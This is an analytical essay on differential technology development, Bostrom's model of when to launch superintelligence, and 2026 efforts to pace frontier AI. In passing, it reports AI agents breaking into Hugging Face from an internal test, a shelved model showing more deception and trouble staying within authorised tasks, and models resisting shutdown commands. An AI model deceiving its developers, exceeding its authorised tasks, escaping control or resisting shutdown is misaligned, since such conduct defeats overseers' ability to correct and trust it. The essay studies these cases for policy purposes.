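Officials who practise "responsible innovation" usually consider one technology at a time and ask how to improve it. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, ask them to consider many technologies together and use some to reduce the risks from others. The paper distinguishes three kinds of technology that can do this.

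| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example | Possible use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the dangerous technology | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Training a model to refuse to help build weapons |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the dangerous technology as it is but limits the harm | Vaccines against engineered viruses | Repairing software before an AI attacker can break in |
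| Substitute technology | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals | A narrow drug-design program instead of a general AI agent |

The categories give a government more options than permitting or banning a technology. A health agency worried about experiments that make viruses more contagious could also pay for a vaccine against the whole family of viruses, or for better screening of DNA orders. Timing also matters within a single technology, because safety features often achieve little when they come late. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons, was slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

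Planners can use the strategy only if they can roughly predict a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". Their claims became more modest over time. The 2022 working paper proposed a "principle", while a later revision offered "one lens" for generating options that officials should then examine more broadly. The published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), dropped the old name. The more modest framing seems right, because a rule that considers only risk could recommend delaying a technology whose benefits far outweigh its dangers.

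Protective work has an advantage over bans when many people make decisions independently. One mistaken laboratory can release a dangerous system, but Sandberg observes that one funder can also start a useful project everyone else has overlooked. If ten funders each have a 30% chance of recognising a good project, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. Offering scientists new money is also politically easier than taking money away. *Preparing for Launch*, from the American think tank IFP, urges the United States to accelerate beneficial and defensive technologies because AI won't, by default, solve the most important problems first.

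Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which favours technologies that help people protect themselves without putting a central authority in charge. Bostrom had included surveillance among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible, since it would make rules easier to enforce. Buterin considers even an effective protective tool bad if it lets a government or company dominate everyone else.

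Some tools might satisfy both men. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen mentions homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it. A company that makes DNA could use it to check orders for dangerous sequences without learning its customers' secrets. But Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to make surveillance in general both effective and safe from abuse. D/acc also helps little when attacking takes far fewer resources than any possible defence. Someone then has to restrict the means of attack, which usually takes the kind of authority Buterin wants to avoid.

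### Telling protective work from dangerous work

People often disagree about which technologies are protective. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, because a company or government might use them to control people. A shield against nuclear missiles could make an attack more likely. The country behind it has less to fear from retaliation, so it might be more willing to strike first, and a rival that expects this might attack before the shield is finished. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who gives it only to their own side before releasing the disease.

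Superintelligence is the most difficult example. Bostrom wanted it to arrive early, partly to shorten the period without defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more than defenders, which would increase the danger.

Experts can also miss a use that later seems obvious. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg still thinks some judgements are reliable. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than an ordinary one long before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is easier when a danger follows from a defining feature like this, when a technology improves in small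 steps, or when it spreads slowly. It is hardest for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects.

AI is a general-purpose technology, so it is more useful to ask who gets a particular ability first than whether AI as a whole is protective. AI that finds security holes in the Linux kernel is protective if the kernel's maintainers can use it for a few months before attackers can, but dangerous if attackers get it first. In this case, planners can change the order by controlling access, without having to decide whether the technology itself is good or bad. Whether the ability is protective may change as access spreads, which supports Nielsen's advice to have independent people re-evaluate such work regularly.

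### Whether alignment research speeds up the danger

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. Sandberg considers it a very clear application of differential development, because methods for making powerful AI safe should arrive before powerful AI does. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much of this research has the opposite effect.

Nielsen mainly fears that superintelligence will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity. He doesn't see obedience as the fundamental issue, because an obedient superintelligence would give people the same destructive power. Developers can train their own systems to refuse dangerous requests, but other people will remove that training or build systems without it. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly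 available language model, and it became far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

Alignment makes AI easier to sell. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success drew huge sums into the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for it anyway. They have much less reason to pay for laws, institutions and defences that protect everyone.

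Nielsen compares the problem with fire. In 2014 Americans spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. That money made buildings and cities safer, and nobody expected to solve the problem by redesigning matches. Nielsen agrees that people need some way to keep AI under control, but he thinks an additional researcher would nearly always do more good by working on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on slowing AI down.

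Nielsen reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who argues that the first superintelligence might become a singleton, a single decision-making power that can prevent any challenge to itself. No rival could then build an unaligned system, and the future would depend on whether the singleton was aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still attract plenty of researchers without encouragement, and that their work has probably brought a singleton closer.

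A better reply is that defenders will need aligned AI too. Nielsen expects work on governance and defence to rely increasingly on AI. People who use AI to design vaccines or repair software need to know that it isn't deceiving them or pursuing its own aims, so alignment is part of the defence he wants. The market doesn't supply all of this alignment. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

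Nielsen's claim that alignment work is well supplied also weakens his charge that it does harm. If a company would otherwise have hired someone else for the same job, the alignment researcher who takes it adds little safety but also does little to speed up AI. This objection is weaker against his advice to work on something more neglected than against his belief that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely.

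The disagreement is about how alignment projects affect two dates, as in the example of the kit and the vaccine. A project may change both when developers can build a dangerous system and when they can control it. If it brings control forward by two years and the system by one, the dangerous gap shrinks by a year, and if those shifts are reversed, the gap grows by a year. Nielsen measures neither shift, and his best example, the training method behind ChatGPT, is unusually commercial. Tests that reveal when a model is hiding its aims probably attract fewer customers, and they could give a company a reason to delay a release.

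## How long to wait for safer AI

If a test leads a company to delay a release, it also delays whatever good the release would do. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing, each day spent making it safer would deprive many of them of centuries of life. Transhumanists such as Max More raise this objection to slowing AI down. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents the most careful version, which shocked some readers because Bostrom's earlier papers had provided much of the case for caution.

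### A delay of ten million years

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, and each lived about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. On the impersonal view, which counts all those lives, settling the stars one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

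Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay would lose only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if the usable future lasted only one billion, 1% of it would be ten million years. It would therefore be worth waiting that long to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Any delay people could realistically cause would last only years or decades.

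Waiting ten million years would still be a bad plan, because humanity would have to survive the wait. Suppose engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would end them. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Binder (2021) weighed the risk from AI against other dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder added that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

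The 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom called that a large disaster, but similar in scale to world poverty and disease. If some of them might live that long, perhaps because medicine becomes able to reverse ageing, they have a reason to want progress to be fast as well as safe. He left open how to balance speed and safety, and the 2026 paper tries to calculate that balance.

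### The 97% threshold

People who oppose building superintelligence often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may die during the surgery but will certainly die without it.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence works as hoped, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone is x, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 for never launching. Launching is therefore better if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

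The general formula also allows for a change in the quality of life. If the chance of dying is m each year, the average remaining life is 1/m years, and if each year has quality q, that life is worth q/m. With 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after it, launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives the threshold:

x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

The threshold is high because the hoped-for gain is very large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten got it, and the others still had 40 years left, the average would be 176 years and the threshold 77%.

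The 97% figure in Bostrom's table of "Acceptable AI-risk" thresholds is the highest risk people should take for their own sake if they had to choose between developing advanced AI now and never developing it. Bostrom does not consider a risk that high acceptable. A civilisation may be able to wait for better safety research, just as a heart patient can often wait for a better surgeon. The calculation also gives no weight to future generations.

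### How long existing people should wait

Suppose the risk of launching today is 50%, and safety research reduces it at a steady proportional rate, r. At r = 0.1, the risk falls to about 45% after a year. With 40 years left on average, each person has a 1/40, or 2.5%, chance of dying during that year. The chance of surviving both the year and the launch is 0.975 × 0.548, or 53%, which is better than the 50% from launching today. At r = 0.01, the risk falls only to 49.5%, and the chance of surviving both is just over 49%, so waiting makes people slightly worse off.

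The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as much as it gains. If the current risk is p, a year of research improves the chance of a safe launch by about r × p. The year of ordinary life is also worth something, about one part in 1,400 of the prize, which is m₁. Against this, a fraction m₀ of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of the prize. The two sides balance when

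r · p + m₁ = m₀ · (1 − p), or p = (m₀ − m₁)/(r + m₀)

At r = 0.1, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which takes nine and a half years from a starting risk of 50%. At r = 0.01, they should launch at any risk below 69%, so with a starting risk of 50% they should launch immediately.

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. If r is 1, the risk falls by 63% a year, and people who start at a 50% risk should wait three years and launch when it is about 2%. If research is very slow, waiting gains them little. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is under ten years whatever the rate of progress. Longer waits are best only if the starting risk is higher. Someone who starts at 90% with r = 0.01, for example, should wait 26 years.

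The impersonal view supports a much longer wait. In the case where people wait nine and a half years, about a fifth of those alive today die before the launch, and the rest face a 19% risk of death. If they waited 40 years instead, the risk would be below 1%, but 63% of those alive today would have died. That is much too long on the person-affecting view, but the extra 30 years are easily justified on the impersonal view, because under the 2003 paper's trade-off between risk and delay, reducing the risk by 18 percentage points would justify a delay of 180 million years.

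Even on the person-affecting view, the model overstates the harm of a short delay. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it applies the same risk of death every year, when most people alive today will die in old age, decades from now. At the actual death rate and r = 0.1, another year of waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 6 or 7%, rather than 19%. At r = 0.01, someone facing a 50% risk does slightly better by waiting a year than by launching immediately. The error shrinks over longer delays, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

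Age also divides people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low mortality that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. She loses almost nothing by waiting for now, so she should want to wait while the risk keeps falling. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should favor launching at a risk of about 50% if r is 0.1. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to hurry than the healthy and comfortable, and infers that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favor an earlier launch. He considers an opposing view, that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years, which would justify much longer waits. He thinks this view is appealing because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

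### Impatience and the quality of life

People may care less about years of life that are far in the future. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, which makes each year of life worth slightly less than the one before it. Without discounting, the 1,400 years of life after a successful launch are worth 35 times as much as an ordinary remaining life. A 3% discount rate reduces that to 1.8 times, because most of those years are too distant to count for much. People then have less reason to risk the years they already have.

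A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. The table shows the best waiting times from his formulas when the starting risk is 50%.

| Assumption | Risk falls by about 9.5% a year (r = 0.1) | Risk falls by 1% a year (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.5 years | No wait |
| 3% discount rate | 11.6 years | 29 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | No wait |
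| 3% discount rate, life ten times as good after launch | 4.0 years | No wait |

Bostrom concludes that changes like these shift the best date in predictable directions, but that most waits should still be short. This conclusion is fair when safety research is reasonably fast. When research is slow, a modest change in how people value the future can change the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and another can reverse it. A leader who wanted a particular answer could easily find assumptions to support it.

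Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people would want to survive to live it. With a 3% discount rate and r = 0.1, a starting risk of 50% would still justify waiting about three and a half years. People are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even though they would live just as long on average as if they refused. Bostrom adds this caution to the model, using estimates from health economics, and finds that it delays the launch somewhat but doesn't change the overall pattern.

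### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before advanced AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it in controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress will then be very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year after that, and slower once the easier problems have been solved.

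Bostrom concludes that, under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes after developers have the system but before they deploy it widely, and lasts from a few months to a few years. He adds that it can even be worth speeding up the earlier stages to reach this productive period sooner.

Testing makes the pause more useful. In another version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working if it keeps failing. The tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

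The advice assumes the burst of safety progress, which is plausible, and also that most of the danger arrives at deployment. But the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, so a laboratory can lose control of a system before releasing it. If a more capable system could escape while researchers were studying it, hurrying to build it would bring forward the danger as well as the research. The best time to pause might then be just before training such a system.

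A long wait would also do less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. Bostrom imagines that people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. This gives people who want to slow AI down a reason to invest in research on ageing, perhaps using narrow AI tools that can't do much else. Bostrom doubts that near-superintelligent AI would reduce death rates quickly by itself, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

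### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, development could move to military laboratories, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. If it stopped AI training while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap when it ended, and the world would have no time to get used to intermediate systems.

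A temporary pause might also turn into permanent stagnation, which Bostrom (2013) lists as an existential catastrophe. The people who control deployment will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always prefer to wait another few decades. By the time they grow old, younger people with their own reasons to wait may have replaced them.

The danger of a pause depends partly on who imposes it. A leading company that uses its lead for extra safety work needs no new authority, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind relatively attractive, but says leads are only a few months long. A government moratorium can last longer, but brings a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. An international ban could prevent development from moving to another country, but if it went on too long, nobody would be left to restart development. He suggests a more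 limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI data centres are idle.

Most items on the list are plausible mechanisms rather than measured effects, and several would also follow from a badly run race. For example, governments can militarise AI without a pause. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that pausing is usually worse than carrying on. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

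### What economists add

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) considers a different benefit, faster economic growth. In its model, AI speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and Jones asks how long society should keep running it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who are already rich gain little from more wealth and would lose everything by dying, so growth is a poor reason for them to risk extinction. If AI also reduces mortality, they should tolerate a much higher total risk, so longer lives are a much stronger argument against delay than economic growth.

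Waiting can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 30, and nobody can undo its release. Releasing it now has an expected value of 2. If a year's wait would reveal whether the system is harmful, people could release it only if it isn't, for an expected value of 8. Even if the delay made the benefits 5% less valuable, waiting would be worth 7.6, so it would still be better than an immediate release, which would also do good on average.

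In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should use this option. Some dangers become visible only when developers scale a technology up, and others emerge with time. The developer in their model may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks, perhaps because it keeps much of the profit and bears little of the harm. The best rule in the model is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the developer can scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. A developer that moves more slowly than the cap does so because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more information, and its caution also benefits the public.

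This rule gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer knows and however willing it is to take risks (within the limits of the model). It is also the only such rule that the regulator never has a reason to replace, which is useful because governments often struggle to commit to a policy. The model treats waiting as a delay in benefits and leaves out people who die in the meantime. Counting those deaths would justify a looser limit, but the option to stop would still have value. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

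A regulator might also promise both a maximum level of danger and a maximum delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when it could keep both promises. Gan's example caps each of three companies' risk of causing a catastrophe at about 1.6% a month and allows a delay of at most a year, so that no rival catches up. Without protection, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times, and each halving would take nearly three months even if they had all the computing power.

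One way the laboratory can keep both promises is to spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development schedule a year late. The supply of computing power quadruples during that year, so the laboratory can carry out its planned capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and devote the rest to safety. The chance of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

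Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of those services over five years. A company probably could not survive that without help. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is about 69% as productive as in Gan's main scenario. If it is fully as productive, seven and a half months of safety work are enough, and customers lose about 4%. If it is less than 57% as productive, no policy can satisfy both promises.

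The lost services are small compared with the lives at stake in Bostrom's model, but his approach would also strongly favour this delay. If each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait, and the wait reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, their chance of surviving both the wait and the AI is about 90%, compared with 25% without the delay. People who care only about those alive today should therefore accept the delay.

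Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how quickly safety research works. In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, which compounds to about 64% a year and corresponds roughly to r = 1. The 8.3% comes from forecasters' judgement of how much a safety regime would help. Two people who agree completely about ethics could still disagree about whether to launch now or in three years if one believes r is 1 and the other believes it is 0.01.

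### Future generations and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's paper is reckless. He calls its restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown conclusions others will use to justify racing ahead. Bostrom left analysis from the impersonal view to future work, and Häggström objects that superintelligence might destroy humanity before that work appears. He also feared that the paper would encourage Amodei to press on at full speed, though Amodei has since called for pacing.

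In online replies to critics, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers should work out what each part implies before combining them, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. That method is reasonable. But he also conceded that people would probably quote the paper without its qualifications, and it contains phrases that are easy to quote as advice, such as the line about the harbour.

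People who give humanity's future even moderate weight, without counting trillions of future lives, would want to wait much longer than the paper's main results suggest. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and r = 0.1, their best wait grows from 9.5 years to about 17.5, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 9%. If they value humanity's survival ten times as much, they should wait about 41 years, until the risk is below 1%.

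Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk figure could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Few would agree to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and the gamble could leave nobody alive. A defender could reply that the gamble is fairer, because everyone has the same chance and nobody dies for someone else's benefit. That is a real difference, but it doesn't help future generations, who could exist after the massacre but not after extinction.

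Parents may want to wait for their children's sake. Bostrom expects such wishes to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch to protect her grandchildren, and a grandson might accept an earlier one to save her. That answer covers only people who are already alive, but many people also want grandchildren who don't exist yet, or simply want the world to continue. He acknowledged those wishes online and said they belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. But the model gives future people no weight at all, which is different from caring less about them.

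Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want for themselves. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Supporters of a fast launch could say that people misjudge their own interests. He replies that imposing a large risk of death on people to give them long lives they hadn't asked for would be extreme paternalism.

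He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which he thinks might go too far. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, but he argued online that a doctor can analyse the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He added that the actual decision will probably come from a far from ideal process, whatever philosophers recommend.

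The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient is already ill and can refuse the operation, but a healthy 20-year-old could not refuse a launch that might kill her. Unplanned development gives her even less say, because competing laboratories would set the date without asking anyone else. A law or treaty falls well short of the consent Häggström wants, but in a democracy she could at least vote for the people who write it.

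## What has been tried to slow or pace AI development

No law or treaty yet sets a pace for AI development, so most of the restraint in 2026 has come from companies' own decisions to wait. Meta had promised to "stop development", and OpenAI to "halt further development", if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely. Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office complained in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Since then, OpenAI has withheld a model and Anthropic has postponed one.

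### Laboratories acting alone

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

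OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, which bound nobody else. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks for a replacement. The episode is good evidence that a failed test can stop a commercial release. Stopping the release probably did less to reduce danger inside the company, where the Hugging Face attack began, because a laboratory can keep using a model it doesn't sell.

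Anthropic intervened at an earlier stage by delaying pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is using the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

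*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic therefore sets the standard and decides whether it has met it. Its embedded evaluators are there to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents. Amodei compares their role to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

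Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's forecasters used their model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both judgements can be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

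The effect is so small because Anthropic has postponed one large training run but not the research around it. Its staff can still run smaller experiments, look for better algorithms and use existing models to help. When pretraining starts in January, it can include whatever they found in the meantime, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November. The postponement therefore delays dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. It could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time well. For example, Anthropic could improve its security enough to stop a rival from stealing the weights, so that the rival has to do the work itself.

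Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the rule lasted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. That is more than the six-week delay achieves, because the rule applies again to every new model.

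Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposals to slowing down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading that the wait would be 14 days per model generation. The waits would total 84 days if there were six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the dangerous level, an assumption he considers optimistic.

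### Limits that several companies would share

A company that waits alone loses ground to the others, as the race models predict, so most proposals since July would bind several companies at once. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier," more than 1,300 according to IFP, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their letter set no speed limit and bound nobody, including their employers, but it prompted others to work out what a limit might look like.

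The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* has four options for American law:

1. A temporary halt to capability research, with companies using all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research.
3. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
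4. A ceiling on each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by outside assessors.

Auditors enforcing the second option would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and much work mixes the two. The AI Futures Project proposes to avoid this problem by making companies publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant.

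The fourth option, a risk ceiling, targets the danger most directly, but it requires someone to be able to measure the risk. The group's example is a ceiling of about 1% a month, which it admits is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the summer, the group called risk ceilings its best guess at the ideal system, but by December it argued that they were the wrong way to pace AI for now and preferred caps on the computing power used for AI research.

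Amodei's proposed legislation would bind every frontier AI company in the United States. A company would have to provide a risk assessment whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run the tests, and the government could block a release or an internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

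The proposed speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's experiment. For 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

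Gould and Bostock (2026) reach a similar result for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep using the best model they are allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland is a check on the calculation but not independent evidence about the world.

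Compliance with a waiting period seems easy to check. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version of a model before using that version for anything except safety tests. The hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, so it would no longer match if the developer later used different weights. The wait could start at ten days and rise to 90, and the auditor could waive it for one version in an emergency. Only a model "substantially more capable" than the last would trigger the wait, so somebody would still have to judge whether a new model met that standard.

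On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity is 5, so a lower number means a better model.

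Perplexity is an attractive measure of capability because it is a single number that developers already calculate during pretraining, long before they have a product to test. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A laboratory could then make its models more capable without improving their perplexity.

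Kaplan's criticism is a strong argument against using perplexity alone. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity could work as one of several measures. This seems right, because a laboratory would find it harder to game all of them. No limit based on perplexity is in force.

### A pause by law or by treaty

A bill announced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and immediately pause the development of advanced AI. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would monitor AI systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

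The bill has had no effect on development so far. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The definition of superintelligence would need revision. The announcement covers AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments or can subvert a command to shut down. Existing systems already surpass people at some tasks, and a model might resist a shutdown command in a test without being able to do much else. The pause has a clear condition for ending, which partly addresses Bostrom's worry about permanent stagnation. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund or staff the agency.

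The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international agreement. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, wants companies to disclose "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. He told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even if its audience probably wouldn't listen.

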